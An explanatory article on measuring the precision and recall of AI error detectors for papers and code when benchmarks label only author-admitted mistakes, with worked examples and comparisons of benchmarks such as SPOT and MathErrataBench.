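# Evaluating AI error detectors when only admitted mistakes are labelled

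## How missing labels distort a detector's precision

An AI error detector reads a piece of work, such as a scientific paper, a proof or a program, and reports mistakes in it. Most current detectors run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Each reported mistake is called a *flag* and consists of a location in the work and a reason to think that something there is wrong. Researchers use detectors to audit published literature, and software teams use them to check code before release. A detector is called an *overseer* when people rely on its flags to supervise other people or other AI systems.

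*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design. One run of OpenAI's GPT-5 reads a paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, contradictions and miscalculations. Another run rechecks each item and deletes the ones that look like false alarms. Across 2,500 published AI papers, this checker averaged 4.7 flags per paper.

Somebody then has to read the flags, and a false one wastes that person's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, put the trade-off into a formula for OpenAI's automated code reviewer, which by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. The expected benefit of a flag should outweigh what it costs to check and the harm it does if it is wrong. Write $p$ for the chance that a flag is correct, $S$ for the cost that a correct flag spares the team,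 $V$ for the cost of having a person check any flag, and $F$ for the damage that a false one does. The average value of a flag is then

$$pS - V - (1-p)F$$

Flags save time on average only when $p > (V+F)/(S+F)$, where $p$ is the probability that a flag is correct, $S$ is the time a correct flag saves, $V$ is the time needed to check a flag, and $F$ is the extra time a false alarm wastes. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct flag saves ten hours, checking takes one hour, and a false alarm wastes one further hour through confusion. The break-even point is then 2/11, or about 18%. At $p$ = 60%, each flag saves the team an average of 4.6 hours, while at 8% the team loses an average of 1.1 hours per flag.

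Readers do give up on bad flags. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, used to pay for security reports. They closed this bug bounty on 1 February 2026 after a flood of junk submissions, as project lead Daniel Stenberg recounts in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026).

### Precision and recall

The chance $p$, taken over all of a detector's flags, is its precision. The usual definition starts from a two-by-two table.

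| | A real mistake | Not a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Detector does not flag it** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision is the share of flags that point to real mistakes, and recall is the share of real mistakes that the detector flags. Neither ratio uses true negatives, which nobody can count because they are the mistakes that a paper does not contain.

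Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a detector that flags every sentence misses nothing. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a milder version of this problem, in which models that write longer critiques covering more points typically score better on recall-like ratings. A test therefore has to count false flags too, which is difficult when some mistakes are unlabelled.

To measure recall, a tester needs a list of real mistakes. If the list is incomplete, the result is still a sound measurement of recall on that list. Precision requires a verdict on every flag, including flags about things no one had looked at before. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes this limit in a test that planted 100 errors in ten papers: "Recall is now measurable; precision is not."

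Many tests get around the problem by using *admitted errors*, which are real mistakes that the author, owner or maintainer of the work has publicly acknowledged through a retraction, correction, revision note or bug fix. These labels are easy to collect, and they are mostly right because authors have little motive to confess to faults that do not exist. A flag that corresponds to an admitted error is a *matched flag*, and any other flag is unmatched. *Apparent precision* is the share of all flags that are matched, so it treats every unmatched flag as false. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) scores detectors this way on SPOT, a benchmark built from 91 author-acknowledged errors. *True precision* is the share of all flags that point to real mistakes, admitted or not. The gap between the two depends on how many real mistakes are unlabelled.

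### From mistake to label

A mistake in a published paper becomes a label only after someone notices it and reports it, the author responds and agrees, and the author or the journal changes the public record. Sometimes this happens quickly. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) gathered statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own findings. One statement concerns a study of hormones and make-up. A colleague who wanted the study's open data for a workshop noticed that the statistical model lacked a term and wrote to the authors. They looked into it for a couple of days, agreed that the key result no longer held, and asked the journal to retract the article.

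Most mistakes get less far. The share of all real errors that end up admitted is the *admission rate*, written $c$. It is the product of the chances of passing each step, given that the mistake passed the ones before:

$$c = p_{\text{noticed}} \times p_{\text{reported}} \times p_{\text{response}} \times p_{\text{agreement}} \times p_{\text{record}}$$

Even with an invented and rather generous 70% at every step, $c$ comes to only 17%.

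Minor mistakes, and mistakes in work that few people read closely, often go unlabelled because no one notices them. A reader who meets a wrong cross-reference usually works out the right one and moves on. Serious problems can also go unnoticed for years. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) checked all 608 papers in one area of stroke research, partly by eye and partly with image-matching software. They found problems in 243 papers, published from 2008 onwards, and nearly all the problems were duplicated or manipulated images. The team was first to spot the problems in 231 of these papers. Other users of PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, had spotted them in five.

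Readers who notice a mistake need somewhere to report it. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, examined 330 leading journals and found that 123 (37%) offered no way to publish a critique. In mathematics, 13 of 15 offered none. Some of the others limited critiques to 175 words or to a two-week submission window. At the journals that accepted critiques, only 39 of 2,066 randomly chosen articles from 2018 (1.9%) had one linked to them. The figure was 13% in clinical medicine and zero in 15 of the 22 disciplines. A labelled set that depends on such critiques will therefore lean heavily towards medicine, whatever the real distribution of mistakes.

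Embarrassing mistakes often go unreported because the person who noticed is the author. A survey by Rohrer's team suggests that researchers commonly lose confidence in their own published results but rarely say so publicly. These unreported mistakes distort a detector's precision only if they are visible in the paper. For example, one psychologist described trying several rules for discarding outliers and keeping an uncommon one that suited the hypothesis. If the paper mentions only the chosen rule, no detector can flag the others.

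**Response and agreement.** The 39 articles in the Hardwicke sample had drawn 58 critiques, 14 of which got no reply. In 41 of the 44 replies, the authors maintained that their core claims were unchanged. Some of those 41 cases may involve no real error, since critics can be wrong and 45 of the 58 critiques raised questions of interpretation, where there may be no plain mistake to concede. Still, disputed errors rarely get past this step, and the errors that do tend to be ones nobody would contest.

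Two of the 58 critiques led to a correction. Ortega and Delgado-Quirós (2023), in *How do journals deal with problematic articles*, traced 14,290 papers that PubPeer commenters had criticized for errors or misconduct, and found a correction, retraction or other editorial notice for 21.5% of them. For honest errors the share was 21.1%. As the Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP points out and Ortega and Delgado-Quirós acknowledge, some PubPeer complaints are unfounded, and journals do not announce the investigations they drop. The share for valid complaints is therefore probably higher, by an unknown amount.

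Public attention seems to affect whether journals correct or retract a paper. In *Internet publicity of data problems in the bioscience literature* (2014), Brookes compared papers whose suspected problems had been discussed online with papers whose suspected problems had stayed private. Journals corrected or retracted the publicized papers about seven times as often. This is a correlation, and the publicized papers may have differed in other ways.

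Labels can also be missing because publishers are slow to act. *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* follows almost 900 papers that its authors had reported to publishers. The publishers reached a decision on fewer than a third, over a median time of more than three years, and settled only 13% within one year. Many tests use recent papers to keep the answers out of a model's training data, so most of the mistakes in those papers will not yet have been through this process.

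Even a retraction may yield the wrong label. *Identification of human gene research articles with wrongly identified nucleotide sequences* lists 712 papers that misidentify a genetic sequence. Journals had retracted 11 of them, but eight of the 11 notices did not mention the sequences. (The list leaves out papers whose sequences had already been corrected, so 11 in 712 is not an estimate of how often such errors get fixed.) If a detector flagged the wrong sequence in one of those eight papers, it would be right, but its finding would not match the stated reason for the retraction.

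The stroke-research audit gives a rough idea of how much missing labels can lower a detector's apparent precision. By July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 problematic papers and retracted 19, and only 12 of those 74 actions were independent of the audit. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 243 problematic papers, so its true precision would be 100%. Its apparent precision would be 5% if only the papers with independent notices were labelled as errors, and 30% if all 74 corrected or retracted papers were.

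### What 40 matches in 500 flags can mean

In an invented example that later sections build on, a tester collects 100 papers with 100 admitted errors in total. A detector raises 500 flags on these papers, and 40 of the flags each match a different admitted error.

| Invented numbers | Admitted error | No admitted error |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 40 | 460 |
| **Not flagged** | 60 | not countable |

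Recall on admitted errors is 40/100, or 40%. Apparent precision is 40/500, or 8%. For true precision, let $u$ be the number of unmatched flags that point to real mistakes:

$$\text{True precision} = \frac{40 + u}{500}, \qquad 0 \le u \le 460$$

True precision could be anywhere from 8%, if every unmatched flag is false, to 100%, if every one is right. The table gives no reason to favour any value in between. Under the costs assumed earlier, a detector is worth using only if its precision is above 18%, so these data are not enough to decide whether to use this one.

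A high value of $u$ could be realistic. The upper end requires at least 500 real mistakes in 100 papers, or five per paper, assuming that no two flags point to the same mistake. Bianchi's checker raised a similar number of flags in refereed AI research, 4.7 per paper, and people confirmed most of the flags they checked.

Apparent precision can also fall when a detector improves. Suppose that 230 of the 460 unmatched flags are right, so true precision is 270/500, or 54%. The developers then improve the detector, and it finds 100 more real mistakes that no author has admitted, with no new false alarms. True precision rises to 370/600, or 62%, but apparent precision falls from 8% to 40/600, or 6.7%.

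How large $u$ is depends on why the 460 flags found no match, and there are three possible reasons.

An unmatched flag may be false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers on papers without planted errors and has a panel judge their flags. For most of the systems, the panel called fewer than 10% of the flags clearly false. But when results were pooled over the leading systems, the panel rejected 30% of flags about mathematics in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Two detectors with the same number of unmatched flags could therefore have very different values of $u$, depending on what the flags are about.

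A flag that matches no label may also be right if the error is *unadmitted*, meaning that nobody responsible for the work has acknowledged it. Bianchi's team checked 316 of their detector's flags by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. The study's own authors did the checking, and they drew the sample from papers where the detector had already reported something potentially substantive, so the figure may not hold for all its flags. They rated 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive and the other two thirds as minor, and minor mistakes seldom prompt a correction.

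The same effect appears in software, in a case where the maintainers themselves judged the reports. In November 2026 Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for security holes, sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as no bug at all, and one as completely wrong. The scanner's precision is therefore 11% if only officially recorded vulnerabilities count as correct, but 91% (41 of 45) if any real problem counts. The project had also recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities, so some of the 36 might have received an official record a year earlier. However, a low confirmation rate can also mean that the reports are much worse than these. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg reported that about 5% of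 that year's submissions, from people and AI together, were genuine vulnerabilities and about 20% were AI-generated junk.

The remaining possibility is that the flag points to an admitted error but the comparison missed the match. This happens often enough to matter. The AI judge used in *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) recognized only 86.8% of the cases where a reviewer had correctly found the planted contradiction. In the invented example, the detector left 60 admitted errors unmatched, so if each has at most one flag, missed matches account for at most 60 of the 460 unmatched flags. At least 400 flags are therefore either false or point to mistakes that no one has admitted.

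## How benchmarks built from admitted errors score flags

Published benchmarks handle unmatched flags, those that correspond to no admitted error, in three ways. SPOT (Son and colleagues, May 2025) counts them all as false. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) calculates precision the same way on its ArxivMathGradingBench but presents the result as a lower bound. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open language models, introduces MathErrataBench, which ignores unmatched flags and measures only recall.

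| | SPOT | ArxivMathGradingBench | MathErrataBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Papers** | 83 | 100 | 200 |
| **Labelled errors** | 91 | 109 | 717 |
| **Labels per paper** | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| **Source of labels** | withdrawal notes and conceded complaints | authors' revision comments | mostly corrections in later versions |
| **Unmatched flags** | false | false, so precision is a minimum | ignored |

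### Treating the labels as complete

SPOT draws its labels from two collections. One is WithdrarXiv, for which Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 14,000 papers withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv and the comments explaining each withdrawal. They sorted the comments into ten reasons with help from GPT-4. Critical errors were the most common reason, with 6,018 cases, ahead of unfinished work (3,143) and papers absorbed into another publication (2,843). GPT-4 identified critical errors reliably, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.997 out of 1 against 1,620 comments that the team labelled by hand.

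Withdrawal rates differ by field. Among the subjects with the most withdrawals, the rate was 8.0% in differential geometry and 4.7% in combinatorics, but only 1.3% in machine learning. Mathematicians may make more fatal mistakes, or they may just be less willing to tolerate a broken proof than other researchers are to tolerate a weak experiment. Either way, a benchmark that relies on withdrawals will contain a lot of mathematics.

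Many withdrawal comments are useless as labels because they admit to an error without identifying it. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) used a language model to search the same 6,018 cases for comments that clearly specified the error. Its final dataset has 1,225 cases, about a fifth of the original number.

SPOT's other source is the comment site PubPeer. Son's team first had GPT-4o select comments that point to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which left 1,855 cases from WithdrarXiv and 25,378 from PubPeer. They then dropped complaints that nobody could check from the paper alone, such as that an image was copied from a different article. To keep the answers out of the models' training data, they also dropped papers from before 2024, with a few exceptions. These two steps left 58 cases from WithdrarXiv and 215 from PubPeer.

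The next filter kept only errors the author had admitted. A withdrawal over a critical error automatically counted as an admission, while a PubPeer complaint counted only if the author had acknowledged the mistake in a reply. Annotators then confirmed that each error was visible in the archived PDF, and a second group audited their work. The 91 remaining errors include 37 faulty equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated figures and 18 mismatches between text, tables and figures. Fifty-nine of the errors led to a correction and 32 to a retraction. Of the 83 papers, 76 have exactly one labelled error.

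An error that gets through all these filters is almost certainly real, so the labels are a good basis for measuring recall. But the same filters probably leave the list incomplete. If a PubPeer thread contained two sound complaints and the author conceded only one, the other would not become a label, and a detector that flagged it would be penalised.

In the test itself, a model receives a paper's text and images and an instruction to report only errors that undermine its scientific validity. A flag is a hit if its location matches a label and GPT-4.1 confirms that both descriptions refer to the same error. The best of the ten models, OpenAI's o3, averaged 21.1% recall and 6.1% precision over eight runs. These percentages imply the following approximate counts for one run:

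$$\text{hits} \approx 0.211 \times 91 \approx 19 \qquad \text{flags} \approx \frac{19.2}{0.061} \approx 315 \qquad \frac{315}{83} \approx 3.8 \text{ per paper}$$

Son and colleagues also report that o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt, which would mean about 17 hits and 274 flags. On either figure, o3 raised fewer than four flags per paper, so it did not overwhelm readers with flags. The detector that Bianchi and colleagues tested raised slightly more per paper, and experts confirmed 83% of the flags they checked. With only 91 labels, 315 flags could not have reached a precision above 29% even if every flag had been right.

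The recall figure is out of date. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in SPOT papers, though with a different grader.

### How SPOT's completeness was checked

Son and colleagues accept that a model could flag a real error outside their list, but consider it highly unlikely. They base this on expert case studies of five of the 83 papers: two in algebraic geometry, two in materials science and one in environmental science. Specialists checked flags from o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for missed matches and for real errors among the unmatched flags. When a specialist was unsure, the team consulted the paper's authors.

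Most of the verdicts went against the models. One mathematics paper had been withdrawn by its authors because of a gap in the proofs of two central theorems. Both models flagged only Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect, and both objections were wrong. In the first materials paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an optimal acid concentration of 0.006–0.016 M and the 0.2 M used in the experiments. The figures are consistent, because the lower one is the concentration in the final mixture and the higher one is the concentration before mixing. The model also flagged comparisons with earlier materials as missing, but they were in a supplement that it had not received.

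Converting the other mathematics paper from PDF to text caused some of the false flags. The software lost some mathematical symbols, and both models reported the resulting errors in the text as mistakes by the authors. After the team improved the conversion, o3 found nothing wrong. Gemini objected that a theorem depended on an assumption the authors had never justified, which the case study calls fair feedback on the writing but not an error. The authors had withdrawn the paper over a hidden assumption in the same theorem, though apparently not the one Gemini questioned.

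The SPOT paper reports only one genuine unlabelled error that a model found in the case studies. The first materials paper gives a surface area of 1,606 square centimetres per gram, and Gemini pointed out that the unit should be square metres, which is larger by a factor of 10,000. The SPOT paper describes this as a probable typo, not a severe error.

Gemini's 10.1% recall and 3.1% precision imply that about 9 of its roughly 300 flags matched labelled errors. If it also found one unlabelled error per five papers across all 83 papers, about 17 more flags would be correct, and its precision would rise from 3% to about 9%. A single case is far too little to establish a rate, but it gives no support to assuming that the rate is zero.

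The second materials paper, on polymer films, may contain further cases. Both models objected that the text describes a simulation to a depth of one micrometre while the plot stops at a tenth of that, and that the paper gives two conflicting conductivities for the untreated film. The case study explains why four of o3's six flags on this paper are wrong but does not discuss these two. Two models can misread a paper in the same way, so their agreement does not prove the objections right, but a reader with the paper could check both in minutes.

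The environmental paper argues against the greenhouse effect. In it, o3 found the labelled error, a base-10 logarithm where the formula needs a natural one, and raised five other flags. One was that the paper confuses the few years a carbon dioxide molecule stays in the air with the centuries a raised concentration takes to fall. If o3 described the paper correctly, this is a real and well-known mistake. Under SPOT's rule the flag is a false positive, and the case study includes no verdict on it.

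Unlike the scoring rule, the appendix on limitations allows that some true errors may be unannotated, including smaller ones unrelated to the main fault. It recommends that experts review what the models flag, and the main text advises readers who doubt that the labels are complete to emphasize recall. o3's true precision on these papers was probably low, since the specialists rejected so many flags, but the case studies cannot show that it was as low as 6.1%.

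Counting unmatched flags as false requires no further expert work, gives a single number for each detector, and penalizes a detector that flags everything. It is also accurate when the list of errors is close to complete. Barkallah and colleagues built a small benchmark of this kind, FirstProofGradingBench, from AI-written proofs of research-level problems. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each proof, and the team kept 16 proofs on which the referees' overall ratings agreed, with 24 errors in total. A single run of their own checker reached 77% precision and 66% recall, and a simpler method reached 76% and 54%. Referees also miss errors, but these referees were trying to find every serious one, whereas an author writing a withdrawal note only has to explain the withdrawal.

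If a benchmark labels only admitted errors and counts every other flag as a false positive, it penalizes a detector for finding real errors that authors have not noticed or admitted. A better detector can therefore score worse.

### Reporting precision as a minimum

Barkallah and colleagues developed a checker that rewrites a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and has a language model check them one at a time. To test it on ordinary research papers with known mistakes, the team searched arXiv for mathematics papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors had posted a new version with a comment about fixing a lemma, theorem or proposition. They used a text search and a small language model to find candidates, then checked these by hand until they had 100 papers, with 109 errors.

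The comments describe errors of varying seriousness. One mentions only "minor corrections" to a theorem and a lemma. In another, the author explains that the proof of a lemma is wrong, that this affects the main result, and that nobody knows whether the result is true. In a third, the author thanks a reader for spotting a miscalculation that didn't affect the main results. Every label records where the error is, such as "Lemma 4.1", but not what is wrong there.

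Barkallah's team point out that these labels cover only some of the errors in the papers. An author may not know about other mistakes, or may have fixed them without saying so in the comment. The number of unmatched flags is therefore an upper bound on the number of false flags, and apparent precision is a lower bound on true precision.

MathErrataBench suggests that authors often fix errors without announcing them. Its labels come mostly from what authors changed in later versions, and it has more than three times as many labels per paper as ArxivMathGradingBench. The comparison is loose, since MathErrataBench covers mainly numerical analysis and also counts exaggerated claims in the surrounding text, but revision comments still seem to leave out many corrections.

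The bound holds only if every match is genuine. In ArxivMathGradingBench, a flag matches if it names the right place, even if its objection is wrong. A detector that rejects Lemma 4.1 for a bad reason gets full credit if the lemma had some other flaw. If 10 of the 40 matches in the invented example were lucky in this way, only 30 of the 500 flags, or 6%, would be guaranteed correct, and the reported minimum of 8% could be too high. Barkallah and colleagues acknowledge that location is only a proxy for identifying the error, and their refereed benchmark also requires the right reason.

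Even a valid minimum for precision is hard to use for comparing detectors. On ArxivMathGradingBench, the block-by-block checker found more of the labelled errors than a model that read the whole paper, and raised fewer unmatched flags. Its true precision could still be lower if the whole-paper model's unmatched flags were right much more often. This would be odd, because the whole-paper model would have to be worse at finding admitted errors but better at finding unadmitted ones. On the refereed proofs, where the precision figures are more trustworthy, the block-by-block checker again had higher recall (66% against 54%) but nearly the same precision (77% against 76%). That test used a stronger model and a different kind of text, so it only partly confirms the ranking.

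The minimum precision is most useful when it is high. If a team needs precision above 18% to break even and the matched flags already put it at 25% or more, the detector is worth using even if every unmatched flag is wrong. A low minimum is inconclusive because the unmatched flags may be real errors. With eight runs pooled, both methods tested on ArxivMathGradingBench raised several unmatched flags per paper, and there is no way to tell from the labels whether those flags are discoveries or noise. No result on such a benchmark can prove that a detector is bad, so the developer of a poor one can always blame missing labels for its score.

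### Reporting recall alone

MathErrataBench avoids the problem by not reporting precision. *K2-Horizon* describes a procedure in which a model reads the full source text of a preprint and lists its issues, each with a location, type, severity and explanation. Typos and matters of style do not count. A labelled issue has to be a concrete mathematical defect, such as a proof step that does not follow or a theorem stated more strongly than its proof supports. Almost a third of the 717 labelled issues are overclaims, and 47 are serious, meaning that a full repair would need an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or that no repair is known. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, decides which labelled issues each list contains.

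The K2 team state that the labels are deliberately incomplete, so they do not penalize models for reporting issues outside the labels. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first of 11 models, finding 77.4% of all labelled issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones. The next four models found between 51% and 54% of all labelled issues, and the lowest-ranked found 22%.

All 11 models together missed 72 issues, and finding more errors in the same papers would not change that number. The average model found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the overclaims in the prose, so checking whether a paper's text matches its mathematics is a real weakness. (The matching could still be biased. The judge comes from the same company as two of the models, including the winner, and the K2 team did not measure whether it favours them.)

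The drawback is that a detector can raise its score by reporting more issues. The K2 team note this, since GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per paper and the other models reported between 2 and 7. If unmatched reports counted as false, Astra's apparent precision would be roughly 18%, because it found 555 labelled issues with about 3,000 reports. Each of the next five models would have an apparent precision of at least 25%, even if it reported 7 issues per paper, or 1,400 reports each. These figures assume that each found issue corresponds to one report. Astra would therefore have the highest recall but lower apparent precision than the next five models.

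Neither ranking shows which model a referee should use. About 12 of Astra's reports per paper match no admitted error. They might be mistakes that the authors never noticed, which would make Astra an even better reviewer than its recall suggests, or they might be false alarms. Publishing the number of reports next to the recall score, as the K2 team partly do, at least lets readers see this uncertainty. A stricter test could limit every model to the same number of reports per paper, say five, and then compare recall.

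### When models flag almost everything

Flags that match no admitted error can be false alarms. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) describes models that clearly flagged too much. It tested three models that run offline, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The main experiment tested their memory of retractions. Given the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed retracted articles, the models identified only 12% to 18% as retracted, and their detailed explanations of the reason were usually wrong. They also rarely invented retractions. Across 34,070 articles that had not been retracted, they did so 55 times in about 49,000 usable answers when they had the full text.

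The memory test matters for benchmarks such as SPOT because a model could name the admitted error by recalling the retraction, without finding the error in the paper. These three models could seldom have done this, even for famous cases, but larger models or models with web access might be able to.

Thelwall then asked the same models whether each published article contained "clear errors" in the design or application of its research methods, and told them to leave out anything they were unsure about. The articles came from eight journals published by MDPI, in fields from the humanities to electronics. The models answered yes for 58% to 100% of the articles on which they gave a usable answer, depending on the model and journal. Gemma reported clear errors in 4,967 of 4,990 articles in the journal *Sustainability*.

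Some of these articles surely have methodological errors, but no labels existed to show which ones. Even so, the models' answers conflict so much that many of the answers must be wrong. Out of the same 1,217 articles in the journal *Humanities*, Gemma reported clear errors in 1,174 and GPT OSS in 702. Gemma therefore answered yes and GPT OSS answered no on at least 470 articles, and one of the two was wrong each time. The share of yes answers depended much more on the model than on the journal.

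Thelwall also checked some of the claims by hand, in 30 articles. Some claims were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point or "increasing" where the author meant "decreasing". Two of the 30 articles had plausible methodological problems, but both problems were too complex for Thelwall to be sure. The check was informal and the models were modest by late 2026 standards, so the result does not apply to a system like GPT-6 Astra. Still, if Gemma were scored on how many flawed articles it identified, it would get close to 100% by flagging nearly every article.

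Adding a second detector to the invented example shows how the three scoring rules can lead to different choices. The new detector, B, reads the same 100 papers as the original, A. B raises all 500 of A's flags and 1,000 more, and it matches 55 admitted errors, while A matches 40.

| Invented numbers | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| **Flags** | 500 | 1,500 |
| **Matched flags** | 40 | 55 |
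| **Precision if the labels are complete** | 8% | 3.7% |
| **Precision as a minimum** | at least 8% | at least 3.7% |
| **Recall on admitted errors** | 40% | 55% |

A tester who treats the labels as complete would choose A, and one who looks only at recall would choose B. Either choice is consistent with the minimums, because B's true precision could be higher or lower than A's. A team that already uses A needs to know whether B's 1,000 extra flags are worth reading. At the costs assumed earlier, a flag is worth reading if it has at least a 2-in-11 chance of being right, so at least 182 of the 1,000 would have to be correct. The labels confirm 15, so the decision depends on whether at least 167 of the other 985 point to real mistakes.

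## Deciding what counts as an error and as a match

Whether at least 167 of detector B's 985 unmatched extra flags are right depends partly on how the tester defines an error. The tester also has to choose the unit to count and set a rule for when a flag matches a label. It is best to write down all three choices before scoring any flags, because each can change the results a lot, and a tester who decides afterwards may favour choices that suit a preferred detector.

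### What counts as an error

Some faults can be confirmed from the work itself, by redoing a calculation, comparing a table with the text or running the code. Matters of judgement, such as whether a sample is big enough or a function is too long, can't be checked this way. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI code reviewers, labels only defects because they can be verified, while style preferences are subjective. Typos, gaps in proofs and overclaims are harder to classify as one or the other.

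It is reasonable to count a typo as an error if it makes the printed statement false and could mislead a reader. The wrong unit that Gemini found in a SPOT paper was probably a typo, but it made a surface area badly wrong. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* uses the phrase "mathematically significant typos" for slips such as a reversed inequality or a missing absolute value sign.

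Definitions of an error differ on whether to include gaps, which are steps whose conclusion may be true but whose argument is incomplete. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) looked for the first false step in 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions. They count a step as an error only if it commits to a false claim, so a plausible claim without a proof passes. *LeanPRM* (2026), a paper on checking mathematical proofs, does count a claim that the preceding steps don't support. Suppose a detector flags a proof for swapping a limit and an integral without justification, but the swap is valid. The flag is a false alarm under Yeadon and colleagues' definition but correct under LeanPRM's.

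One compromise is to give gaps their own label. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) separates critical errors, which are demonstrably false or illogical, from major and minor justification gaps. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes grading instructions with a similar split and uses the swapped limit and integral as its example of a gap. *Winning Gold* acknowledges that minor gaps "may not even be well defined", because an argument that seems incomplete to one reader may seem concise to another. The definition therefore has to specify a reader, such as a specialist in the field or a graduate student.

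The definition of an error should also cover missing assumptions, which people and AI graders can treat differently. In a case from *QEDBENCH* (2026), a human expert gave only half marks to proofs that needed a graph to be connected but never stated that it was. AI graders did not penalize the omission properly.

An overclaim can be checked if the paper contains both the claim and the result it exaggerates, such as a claim in the abstract that a method works for all graphs and a theorem that covers only connected ones. Whether an improvement is "substantial" is usually a matter of opinion. The choice of which overclaims to count as errors matters most for benchmarks that label many overclaims, such as MathErrataBench.

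Severity needs a separate score, because many real errors do little harm. Yeadon's team found 24 solutions that reached the correct answer despite a false step. In eight, the mistake was in an exploratory passage or the model later repaired it. In seven it concerned a side claim, and in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic slip that did not affect the answer. Only two had a broken main argument. One of those two answered a question about how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly assumed that the nonzero values come in identical pairs. The two values it treated as equal are about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count happened to be right. In a proof, the same kind of mistake would invalidate the argument even if the theorem were true.

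A simple severity scale is based on what the author would have to change if the flag is right: the main conclusion or its argument, a secondary result, or only the wording. Son and colleagues instead infer severity from what happened to the paper, counting a retraction as worse than a correction. This takes little work, but it partly measures how authors and journals behave. In CR-Bench-v2, an AI model rated each defect's severity from the bug report and the fix. When GPT-5.2 could revise its own review, it found 46% of the high-severity defects, 27% of the medium ones, and 33% overall. The overall rate would understate its usefulness to a team mainly concerned with serious bugs.

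### Flags, errors, steps or papers

Precision and recall also depend on the unit. A tester can count flags, distinct errors, steps or lemmas, or whole papers.

Nobody can count true negatives when the unit is a flag or a distinct error, because there is no fixed list of things a detector could have flagged. It may flag any symbol or sentence, or a conflict between two distant passages. *Constructing a semantic predication gold standard from the biomedical literature* describes a related problem in labelling medical texts. Annotators were free to choose which words to mark, so the number of possible annotations was enormous and the usual correction for chance agreement was hard to calculate.

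Without true negatives, a tester cannot calculate specificity, the share of correct items that a detector does not flag. Dividing the text into pieces makes the calculation possible, but the result depends on the size of the pieces. Suppose that each of the 100 papers in the invented example has 50 paragraphs and 500 sentences, and that all 460 unmatched flags are false and fall in different paragraphs. The same flags then give a specificity of about 91% by paragraph and 99% by sentence.

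Whole solutions or papers do give a fixed count, provided that some of them are free of errors. Yeadon's team had 130 clean solutions and 107 flawed ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash would have ranked first on recall alone, because it flagged 97% of the flawed solutions, but it passed only 8% of the clean ones.

With large units, a detector can get credit without finding the fault. When the eight detectors did not have the reference answer, they flagged 62% of the flawed solutions on average but identified the faulty step in only 26%. Yeadon's team also calculated the score of a program that only compares each final answer with the correct one. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed) would be 0.888, compared with 0.844 for the best detector working without the reference answer. The program reads none of the steps, so it would miss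 all 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step.

The choice of unit can also change how detectors compare. Barkallah and colleagues tested their block-by-block checker on AI-written solutions to competition problems. It had a better trade-off between precision and recall than a model reading the whole proof when they counted by step. When they counted whole proofs as right or wrong, it still had much higher recall, but its precision was no longer consistently higher.

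**Duplicates.** A detector that runs several times, or comments on every consequence of a mistake, will report some mistakes more than once. Suppose, for this calculation only, that 230 of the 460 unmatched flags in the invented example are right, and that 150 of the 460 repeat an earlier unmatched flag. Merging the repeats leaves 350 distinct allegations.

| Invented numbers | Correct | Total | True precision |
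|---|---|---|---|
| **Every flag counted** | 270 | 500 | 54% |
| **Merged, if the repeats restate real mistakes** | 120 | 350 | 34% |
| **Merged, if the repeats restate false alarms** | 270 | 350 | 77% |

Apparent precision rises from 8% to 11% in both merged cases. If people have to open every flag, counting them all gives a better estimate of reading time, although repeats are usually quick to dismiss. Counting each distinct allegation once shows how often the detector's allegations are correct. Both figures are worth publishing.

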